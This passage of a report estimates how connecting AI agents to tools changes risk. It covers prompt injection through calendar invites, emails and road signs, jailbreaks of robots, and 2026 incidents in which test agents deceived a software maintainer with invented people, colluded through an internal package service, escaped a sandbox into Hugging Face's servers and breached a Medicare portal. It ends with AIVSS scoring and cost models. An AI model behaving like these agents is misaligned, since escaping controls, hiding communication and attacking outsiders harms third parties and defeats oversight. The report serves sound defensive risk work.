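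This interaction effect involves thousands of heaters, so a household cannot see it by assessing its own. The household also suffers little of the harm, which falls on everyone who loses power. The maker can judge the risk better, because a flaw in one model may give an attacker control of the whole product line at once. If attackers already control 80,000 heaters, a maker that sells another 30,000 with the same flaw takes the total past the threshold.

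The damage from an attack also depends on the state of the grid. An attack that did almost nothing to the Polish grid in the 2004 data caused an 86% outage in the 2008 data, probably in part because more lines were already heavily loaded. Wind and solar power also tend to reduce a grid's inertia, so the same number of hijacked devices can do more damage on a windy day. An estimate of severity therefore has to specify the state of the grid as well as the attacker's resources.

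Soltan and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They had not fully modelled the grid's existing protections, such as cutting off some customers early to keep power on for the rest, so their cascades may be worst cases. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. The devices must also all be on the same grid, a restriction that did not apply to the Mirai attack, which hijacked about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices. If the ratio from the small western model held for a grid the size of Poland's, an attacker would need four to six million air conditioners, or around a million water heaters, to disconnect the generators.

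In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) included the missing protections in their own simulation of a North American transmission system. The system had more than 5,000 junctions, compared with 3,120 in the Polish data for 2008. Some attacks split the grid into separate parts or triggered deliberate power cuts to some customers, but the grid withstood a wide variety of attacks without a total blackout.

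The two studies used different grids, so the second does not prove that Poland would have coped in 2008. It is still the better guide to a well-protected grid, because the protections determine whether the first failure spreads. The 86% figure is best read as an upper limit. Even so, a deliberate cut that leaves a district without power is far worse than anything one hijacked heater could do.

Grid operators can also buy more protection. In a 2019 follow-up, Soltan and colleagues described two methods for running a model of the New England grid so that no line would overload even if an attacker changed demand by 8% at every location. The methods raised operating costs by at most 6% and 2%. Both assume the grid already has enough inertia and spare generating capacity to survive the first few seconds of an attack.

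### Homes and robots that take orders in words

In the car and grid cases, an attacker needed software flaws or control of many devices, but when a language model controls the devices, the attacker may need only text. Nassi and colleagues hid prompt injections in calendar invitations and got an assistant to open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. Before the assistant had tools to control them, the same invitation could have misled the owner or exposed her messages, but it could not have moved anything in the building. The windows and boiler were already on the internet, and the assistant added a way to reach them through text that a stranger could write.

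Nassi and colleagues rated each threat they analysed by combining how practical the attack was with how much harm it could do, and put 73% in the high or critical range. After taking Google's new defences into account, they lowered the ratings to between very low and medium. The windows could still open as far as before, so most of that drop has to come from attacks becoming harder to carry out. The ratings are expert judgements about a list of scenarios, and the 73% is a share of those scenarios, not of users or invitations.

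*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes prompts to overcome a model's refusals. The researchers tried it on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, and often got every harmful action they asked for. When such a prompt works on a chatbot, it produces text that somebody still has to act on, whereas a robot carries out the action itself.

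How much severity this adds depends on the baseline. In that study, the attacker was the person giving the robot its orders. An ordinary remote-controlled robot never refuses an order, so a robot whose refusals fail is no more dangerous than an ordinary one with the same abilities. But if its owner lets it work near people because she believes it will refuse to hurt them, it is more dangerous than she expects.

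An attacker who cannot send a robot commands may still be able to write them where the robot will see them. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs with misleading instructions on language models that steer simulated drones and cars, and on a small real robotic vehicle, and found that the models could treat the words on a sign as instructions. False signs can mislead human drivers too, but a driver would not obey a sign that told her to do something absurd. The possible harm per vehicle is high, but a sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. An attack through a service shared by thousands of robots would not have that limit.

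### From demonstrations to attacks

Few of these demonstrations have led to known attacks of the same kind. The regulator had recorded no criminal use of the Jeep flaw when it opened its inquiry. The best-known attack on a power grid, which affected about 225,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, went through the grid's own control systems rather than household appliances. That fits the model in which attackers take the easiest route, since the older route still worked.

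The shortage of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because researchers usually report a flaw to the maker, who fixes it, before they publish it. Sprint closed the Jeep's long-range route within days of the first news story, so criminals had almost no time to copy the attack. Without the demonstration, the route would have stayed open longer, and nobody knows whether criminals would have used it.

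For the front door, these cases help estimate severity, but the yearly probability has to come from other evidence. They also show why a household and a lock maker can describe the same attack so differently. The group abroad that emailed 500,000 homes added only $5 a year to each household's expected loss. To the lock maker, the resulting 500 burglaries are a single event that costs its customers $2.5 million. The total expected loss is the same, since 500,000 × $5 is $2.5 million, but the scale of the attack appears in the household's calculation only as a small probability, which makes it hard to see how large the event would be.

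The maker could try to limit that scale, as Sprint did, by refusing to open an unusual number of doors at once, but a simple limit would fail with these figures. If each of the 500,000 assistants opens its door 150 times a year, the lock service handles about 205,000 openings a day, and the group's 2,500 would add only about 1%. The company that runs the assistant is more likely to notice, because it can see that thousands of its customers have just received the same email.

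## Software cases in which connection changed the severity of a failure

The car, grid and smart-home cases were mostly demonstrations, but some software failures have reached strangers' systems. The organisations involved have published their own accounts, which we can use to ask how severe each failure would have been if one connection had been missing.

### An office assistant and a sales chatbot

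Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and any file the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw that the security company Aim Labs found in it. An attacker with no account at the company sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, the answer includes an image link that sends the information to the attacker as soon as the image loads. *EchoLeak* calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, but must still ask Copilot a suitable question.

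Before the company installed Copilot, employees could already read their files and strangers could already write to employees, so the installation gave nobody a new permission. But a stranger who wanted to get a file out by email had to trick a person into sending it. Copilot removed that obstacle because it had access to both the stranger's text and the company's files. If it had had access only to mail, it could have leaked only mail, and it would never have seen the stranger's instructions with access only to files.

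No victims are known. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published it in June 2025, and said that no customers had been affected. "Real-world" in the paper's subtitle means that the product was in commercial use, not that criminals had used the attack. The attack got past Copilot's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outgoing links and a browser rule against loading content from unapproved sites. Microsoft repaired these defences and let Copilot keep reading both mail and files, so it evidently considered the combination worth the risk.

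Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database service. For each of them, Drift held an access token, a stored key that lets one program into another without a password. In August 2025 thieves stole these tokens and spent about ten days copying data out of the businesses' Salesforce accounts, partly to look for passwords to other systems. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

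The chatbot did not malfunction, and the thieves did not need to manipulate it. Without Drift's link to Salesforce, the same theft would have exposed little beyond Salesloft's own data and its customers' chats. The link determined what each business could lose, and because everyone's tokens were kept in one place, one theft exposed several hundred businesses. A business that assessed only its own chatbot could not have seen this wider exposure.

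### A hacking test with the internet left on

In the summer of 2026, agents attacked outsiders without a thief or hijacker directing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack by giving agents exercises on simulated networks. In late July, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do.

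In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent strangers harmful files and left instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

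| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All the agents could reach the internet, so the connection alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved in a fifth of its runs. But those runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

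If an agent had tried to deceive a simulated maintainer on a closed network, AISI would have had a striking test result, but no one else would have been affected. According to OpenAI, AISI counted Sol's actions as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the test network.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes how AISI later replayed the scenario as a test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, though the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Anthropic, the model's maker, called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. Researchers could study this tendency without a live network, but perhaps they needed one to discover it, since the designer of a closed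 exercise might not have thought to include a maintainer whom an agent could deceive.

AISI deliberately gave the agents this connection so that they could download tools, but it also let them open accounts, publish code and write to strangers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An assessor should discard such an estimate whenever the model changes. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outside targets alone, an instruction that made a large difference when it later tested GPT-6 Astra. In July, its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after data had begun to leave, and the last protection against the malicious code was a maintainer who read it carefully. AISI now requires a justification for each grant of internet access and is building monitors that can block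 an action during a test.

### Agents that found their own way out

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and announced that an AI agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was. The intruder was in fact many agents, all OpenAI's. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, as AISI had.

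OpenAI (2026) noted in an update to its first disclosure that its agents, unlike AISI's, had no direct internet access. They could install software packages through an internal service that fetched the packages from the internet. The agents used this service to gain two powers that nobody had granted them. They left messages for one another through it, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

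METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research colleague to OpenAI for a total of six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that the scorer would reject any they had not earned. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

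The agents did real but limited harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, stole production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but its staff had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

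OpenAI's records contain something close to a before-and-after comparison. On 8 May an agent was stuck on a spreadsheet task because it could not open files stored online. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, leaving only a stray file. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and in July the same kind of attempt reached another company's servers. The agents' conduct hardly changed, but while the route was closed, that conduct was at most a finding about training.

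The agents also ran without the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when these were in place. The agents might then never have used the route, but even with reduced safeguards they would have had no outsider to attack if the route had not existed. Most of the harm therefore looks like an interaction effect between the connection and the reduced safeguards, and no share of it can be attributed to the connection alone.

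OpenAI also had chances to reassess. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June responders traced an alert to agents using the package service to communicate, and decided the test did not have to stop. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders of the response had not yet understood what the agents were using the service for, so their repairs left the agents able to gain a similar power.

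On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's internal files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The prime minister also said the agent was not believed to have done so "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

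Without web access, the agent could have done little more than report that it lacked the figures, which would barely have counted as a test result. It had evidently been given web access for its research, but not access to the inside of the portal. In Stein's census, searching the web counts as perception rather than action. But every page request also sends a message to another computer, and a poorly protected server may carry out instructions contained in that message.

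Most of the harm came after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. For twelve weeks after the breach, the agency did not know about a flaw that someone else might have found. The email took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and the government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

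### What a list of grants leaves out

An assessor who went through OpenAI's grants one at a time would have found a tool for installing packages and probably given it a low score. To include the powers an agent may obtain for itself, write d for the expected harm from the tool as granted. For each further power that the tool might lead to, write q for the probability that the agent obtains it and h for the expected harm if it does. Then

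ΔR = d + q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …

Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of the package service itself would cost $1,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance per year that agents use the service to reach the internet, and that the expected harm if they do is $5 million. Internet access then adds $100,000 a year in expected harm, about 99% of the total added risk, although it appears on no list of permissions.

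Estimating q is difficult because q depends partly on flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI had tested its sandbox (the isolated computer in which each agent works) and still missed several flaws. An assessor can estimate the other factor more accurately by checking what the service behind each tool can reach. The package service had its own internet connection, so an assessor would have found that it could reach the whole internet. The Jeep's radio had the same kind of weakness.

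Some of these powers do not depend on a flaw. The first message board, in May, used the shared login that OpenAI had given every agent for installing packages. The same problem can arise in a household if the assistant opens the door with the owner's full login to the lock service, because that login may also let it create guest door codes. The owner should either count the creation of guest codes among the powers she is granting or give the assistant a login that can only lock and unlock the door.

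### OpenAI takes the web out of training

OpenAI did more than repair the package service. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

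OpenAI in effect judged that the power was not worth its added risk. Models presumably learn something useful from working on the live web, and a company competing to build the best model has good reason to keep that advantage. Giving it up suggests that OpenAI took the risk seriously. But OpenAI made the decision after a public break-in, when it also had a reputation to repair, so the decision is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

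The burden of the new safeguards is only partly known. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of that month. The two pauses together lasted nearly four weeks. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model computation it covers. These burdens come from the safeguards as a whole, and some would have arisen even if training had kept its web access.

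Removing internet access also leaves a problem unsolved, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have it to begin with. Removing it would have prevented something like the AISI incident, in which agents used a connection they already had. To stop agents that look for a way out, OpenAI depends on other measures, such as separating networks so that one compromised service does not open a path to the internet, and having its own models continually test those barriers.

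Withholding access can give an agent a reason to look for it. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May did so because its task needed files it could not open. The July test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. AISI also suspected that very hard or misconfigured tasks had pushed its agents towards breaking the rules, though some misbehaved even when they had what they needed. These cases support giving offline agents tasks they can finish offline, and rewarding them for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI has begun to do. They are weak grounds for giving agents internet access, since agents with a legitimate connection also misused it.

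### Failures make news and quiet grants do not

All these cases are known because something went wrong. An agent that has internet access for a year and does nothing remarkable with it produces no incident report, so published cases are a poor guide to how often a connection causes harm. The number of published failures depends on three quantities:

published failures = grants × failure rate × share of failures published

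*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. That count could come from 1,900 risky grants with a 1% failure rate if OpenAI found and published every failure, or from 38,000 grants with a 0.1% failure rate if it published half of them.

The review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs. Even if all 19 cases came from that review, dividing them by one billion gives a rate of about two in 100 million. That is too low to use as an estimate for any particular connection, because most of the runs probably had no connection worth misusing and nobody knows how many failures the review missed.

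Some failures also stay hidden. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The company also argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

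OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure framework and published its first six reports under it in September (covered in Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026)). But it added four more in October, including two incidents that it rated "critical" and took months to find and disclose. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were until such reviews cover them.

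Publicity also affects how many incidents are reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that, within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Three companies reporting in one summer may mean that agents had become more dangerous, or that one discovery made the others check their records. METR, an independent investigator, acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this had influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

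Counts from public incident databases are a poor guide to how often serious harm occurs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that labels AI incidents from press articles. One entry, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), records a fault that caused only inconvenience, but a simple count would give it the same weight as the Hugging Face break-in.

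These biases distort estimates of severity less. A single well-documented case is enough to show that agents with a package tool can end up on another company's servers. But the average harm in published cases is probably higher than in all failures, because minor failures are less likely to be reported. The record also overrepresents connections that made matters worse, because nobody writes an incident report when web access lets an agent find its answer honestly instead of attacking a package service.

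AISI's 112 uneventful runs are valuable because readers can use them to calculate how often the ten bad ones occurred, though that rate applies only to hard hacking tasks with the filters off. The maker of the household's assistant could similarly report how many homes have connected their locks. Ten reported burglaries in a year would mean a 1% risk if 1,000 homes had connected their locks, and a 0.001% risk if a million had, assuming every such burglary was reported.

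## Combining the parts into one estimate

The owner of the front door now has a rough figure for each part of the risk, but she needs to combine them into one estimate to decide whether to connect the lock. Security teams usually either rate the danger on a scale from 0 to 10, which is quick, or model how the harm would happen and estimate the loss in money, which takes much longer.

### Scoring an agent from 0 to 10

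Most security teams already use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, has extended it to AI agents in a system called AIVSS. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

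B is the CVSS base score. F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor rates 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | An agent gets the full point if it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts on critical systems without a person's approval |
| Tools | has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | plans and acts directly on prompts in ordinary language |
| Context | bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings |
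| Non-determinism | can respond very differently to the same input |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | keeps its memory from one session to the next |
| Identity | can take on other roles or permissions as it runs |
| Multi-agent | works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | can change its own tools or code |

T, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

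An agent's tools rate 0 if it has none or can only read, 0.5 if it can also write within tight limits, and 1 if it has wide authority. Moving from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds (10 − B) × 0.05 × T × M to the score, whatever the other nine factors are. Two of OWASP's worked examples have base scores near the ends of the scale. In one, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers (B = 2.1). In the other, an attacker takes over an agent that can write code and uses it to infect a company's internal systems (B = 9.4). With T at 0.97 and no mitigation, the broader tools would add

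7.9 × 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 0.38 points to the first score, and

0.6 × 0.05 × 0.97 ≈ 0.03 points to the second.

The same tools thus add 13 times as much to the minor flaw as to the severe one.

### What a severe flaw leaves to add

The formula assumes that a new power can't make an already severe flaw much worse. This is reasonable if the flaw already gives an attacker everything the new tool could. For example, if a hacker fully controls the phone that opens the owner's lock, connecting the lock to her assistant gives him nothing new.

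AIVSS adds little for a new tool when the base score is already high, which is wrong if the tool reaches something the attacker could not get at before. Suppose any stranger can hijack an assistant and read the whole inbox. That flaw could score close to the top of the scale, so connecting the assistant to the front door lock would add only a few hundredths of a point, even though the stranger could now also get into the house. The easier the hijack, the more the lock adds to expected harm. CVSS combines ease of attack and damage in one number, so when the base score is high, a new tool may add very little risk or a great deal.

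The current version of CVSS partly corrects for this by rating harm to the flawed system separately from harm to connected systems. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools, so a new tool may also raise the base score. Two more of OWASP's examples have the same CVSS ratings except that in one, the harm spreads to connected systems and the attacker must already be on a nearby network. That example has a base score of 9.4, and the other has 8.7. But the AIVSS formula adds only part of such a rise to the final score. For an agent whose factors add up to 8, raising the base score from 8.7 to 9.4 raises the final score by 0.16.

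The result also depends on where an assessor draws the system's boundary. In another example, false data leads an AI agent at a water plant to shut off a city's supply. OWASP rated the harm to connected systems as none, which gave a base score of 6.9 and a final score of 9.2. The agent that infects a company's internal systems scored higher, at 9.9.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws, but the gaps between scores have no fixed size. It advises against averaging scores and says to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both fall in the "critical" band (9.0 and above). Subtracting one AIVSS score from another therefore can't measure marginal risk, which is a difference between two amounts. At most, an assessor can see whether a new power moves a flaw into a higher band. An extra 0.38 points would move a score of 6.7 from medium to high, but a score of 7.1 would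 stay in the high band.

The ten factors are also ordinal, yet the formula adds them up with equal weights, so a lasting memory counts for as much as broad control of tools. Somebody had to choose those weights, as with the damage-effort ratio. The mitigation factor matters more than any single tool, since rating the safeguards as strong multiplies the score by 0.67, which cuts a 9.9 to 6.6, from critical to medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

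The score can also stay the same when a new power adds risk. Suppose the household assistant's vulnerability to planted emails has a base score of 5.0. Connecting the lock raises its tools rating from 0 to 0.5 and its autonomy rating from 0 to 1, which adds 5 × 0.15 × 0.97 ≈ 0.73 points. If the owner then connects the garage, a burglar has a second way in, but neither the ratings nor the score changes.

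AIVSS is still useful for deciding which of a hundred agents to look at first. For cases like the online assistant, whose score rose from 2.1 to 7.1 almost entirely because of the agent's own features, OWASP sensibly recommends limiting what the agent can do, since repairing the original flaw would barely help. OWASP also asks for a new assessment, including a check for dangerous combinations, whenever someone adds a tool.

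### Modelling an attack in money

A model that estimates harm in dollars allows subtraction. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. They worked in six steps:

1. They sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and chose nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state.
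2. For each scenario, they wrote the yearly harm as the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. They split each attack into stages, using a public catalogue of intruders' aims called MITRE ATT&CK. Typical stages are getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines.
3. They estimated each number for attackers without useful AI, from police reports, security companies' data and past cases. An expert reviewed each set of estimates.
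4. They chose two hacking benchmarks to represent what an AI model can do.
5. They asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For all nine scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave estimates, playing five different experts.
6. They connected the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They then drew random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to get a range for the total.

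An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

The human experts assessed a scenario in which ransomware gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software. The gangs copy the companies' data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The table shows the most likely value of each number, and the values for AI come from the simulated experts.

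| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Product | $102 million | $258 million |

By this reckoning, AI multiplies the yearly harm by about two and a half, mostly by making attacks more likely to succeed.

The random draws give a much less definite answer. With AI, the most likely total is $103 million a year, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The small gap between that $103 million and the $102 million in the table doesn't measure how much risk AI adds, because the two are different kinds of figure. The $102 million is the product of twelve best guesses, nine of them for the stages of the attack, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided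 distribution.

The width of the ranges can also distort the result. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's. A few very bad outcomes can account for much of an average, so cutting off the extremes lowers it even if the best guess stays the same.

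The simulated experts also gave lower estimates of the added harm than the human experts, whose estimates were sometimes more than ten times as high. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and its figures for AI are over a year old. A second case, which may now be closer to reality, assumed an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The most likely total in that case was $196 million.

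### A new tool in place of AI

An assessor can adapt this method to a new power by comparing an agent with and without the tool, rather than attackers with and without AI, and by replacing the benchmarks with tests of the agent. For an assistant that can open the front door, the stages might be that a planted email reaches the inbox, the assistant reads it, the assistant obeys it and opens the door, and a burglar arrives before anyone notices. The same network can include other tools. For example, the last stage is more likely to succeed if the assistant can also read the calendar, and the model includes that interaction without a separate calculation.

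The method needs two changes. It covers only deliberate misuse, so the assessor has to add separate branches for mistakes and for the agent pursuing aims nobody gave it. It also works best for attacks that already happen, because experts can judge how much more common or successful those would become. Hijacking the agent to open the front door has a baseline of zero, so multiplying the baseline can't produce an estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with attacks that do not yet exist, where someone has to estimate the actual numbers.

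### Adding up the front door

The invented figures for the household already put the lock's added risk at $40 a year, from a 0.8% chance of a $5,000 burglary. That 0.8% has three parts:

- **Hijacking.** Two planted emails arrive each year, each has a 0.5% chance of working, and half of successful hijacks lead to a burglary. This gives 2 × 0.5% × 50% = 0.5%.
- **Mistakes.** The assistant wrongly opens the door once in its 150 openings a year, and a burglar has a 0.2% chance of taking advantage.
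- **An aim nobody gave it.** There is a 0.1% chance that it starts leaving the door open for parcels and a burglar walks in.

So

ΔR = (0.5% + 0.2% + 0.1%) × $5,000 = $40.

The hijacking figure includes the $15 that depends on the calendar, because the calendar raises the share of hijacks that would lead to a burglary from a fifth to half.

None of these inputs is certain. The table shows how ΔR changes when the owner varies one input and keeps the others at her best guess.

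| Input | Low | Best guess | High | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted emails a year | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | $18 to $265 |
| Chance that each email works | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | $20 to $140 |
| Hijacks that lead to a burglary | 20% | 50% | 80% | $25 to $55 |
| Wrong openings a year | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | $31 to $80 |
| Chance that a burglar uses a wrong opening | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% | $33 to $80 |
| Chance of a burglary from the parcel habit | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | $36 to $60 |
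| Loss per burglary | $2,500 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $20 to $120 |

The number of planted emails matters most, but it is also the hardest input for her to find out, because it depends on whether criminals target her or her brand of assistant. She can measure wrong openings with a few hundred rehearsals, but even a perfect measurement would leave most of the uncertainty. The low and high figures for wrong openings are roughly what GPT-6 Astra's error rates in OpenAI's coding and office tests would imply for 150 openings.

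The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough way to combine them is to take the logarithm of the factor by which each input changes ΔR, square these logarithms, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about $10 to $600 a year, which is wide for a single door but narrower than the range for ransomware.

The $40 is also too low as an average. Suppose the owner gives the low and high figures for planted emails a 10% chance each and her best guess the other 80%. The average ΔR is then

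0.1 × $18 + 0.8 × $40 + 0.1 × $265 ≈ $60.

The high case raises the average by far more than the low case lowers it. Since R is expected harm, the $60 is the figure to use. She was willing to let her total risk rise by $60 a year, so this uses up the whole amount.

Whether the lock is worth this depends on what it does for her. Suppose she would pay $120 a year to stop waiting at home for plumbers and couriers. Each planted email a year adds $12.50 to ΔR, and the other two parts add $15, so the risk equals the benefit when

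$15 + $12.50 × n = $120, or n ≈ 8.4.

She now needs to know only whether to expect more than about eight planted emails a year, not the exact number. That question is easier to answer, and the assistant's maker may have data on it.

### Comparing with a narrower grant

She could also give the assistant less than full control of the lock. She could have it ask her to tap her phone before it opens the door, or let it lock the door but never open it. Suppose that with the tap she catches nine out of ten bad requests, but values the arrangement at only $90 because she sometimes misses a genuine one. An assistant that can only lock the door saves her from going back to check it, which she values at $20. But it has a 2% chance each year of locking her out, and a locksmith costs $150. With either of the broader grants, the assistant could let her back in.

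| Grant | ΔR, best guess | ΔR with 20 planted emails | Value to her | Value minus ΔR, best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and lock freely | $40 | $265 | $120 | $80 |
| Open only after a tap | $4 | $27 | $90 | $86 |
| Lock but not open | $3 | $3 | $20 | $17 |

Full control is better than no control, since it adds $120 of value and $40 of risk. But it is worse than the tap, because it adds $36 more risk for only $30 more value. An owner who considers only full control or nothing would miss that the power beyond the tap is not worth the added risk.

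The tap has a much larger advantage if planted emails are common. With 20 a year, full control leaves her $145 worse off, while the tap still leaves her $63 better off. But on the best-guess figures, the tap beats full control only if she is attentive enough to catch more than three-quarters of the bad requests.

The assistant that can only lock the door is the safest choice if she has no confidence in her estimates. Planted emails hardly affect its risk, because the worst they can cause is a lockout. This assumes that anyone inside can still open the door by hand, which matters in a fire.

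### How official guidance asks the question

Government agencies have advised organisations on the same decision, though without this kind of arithmetic. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps, dams and power plants. It advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet their needs, and only then to weigh the benefits of AI against its costs and risks, including a larger attack surface. It also advises them to consider whether they can maintain the AI system.

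CISA and its partners advise operators who go ahead to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to manual control or ordinary automation. They also suggest having the equipment's network send data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing access to the network. In the household example, the lock could tell the assistant whether the door is locked without accepting commands from it. The assistant could then remind the owner that she had left the door unlocked. Someone who hijacked the assistant could also learn this, but could not use it to unlock the door.

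The guidance includes an example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures. The company sets numerical targets for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It describes the main risk, replacing equipment too early, without estimating its probability or cost. A manager could use the example to check whether the system had delivered its benefits, but not whether those benefits were worth the added risk.

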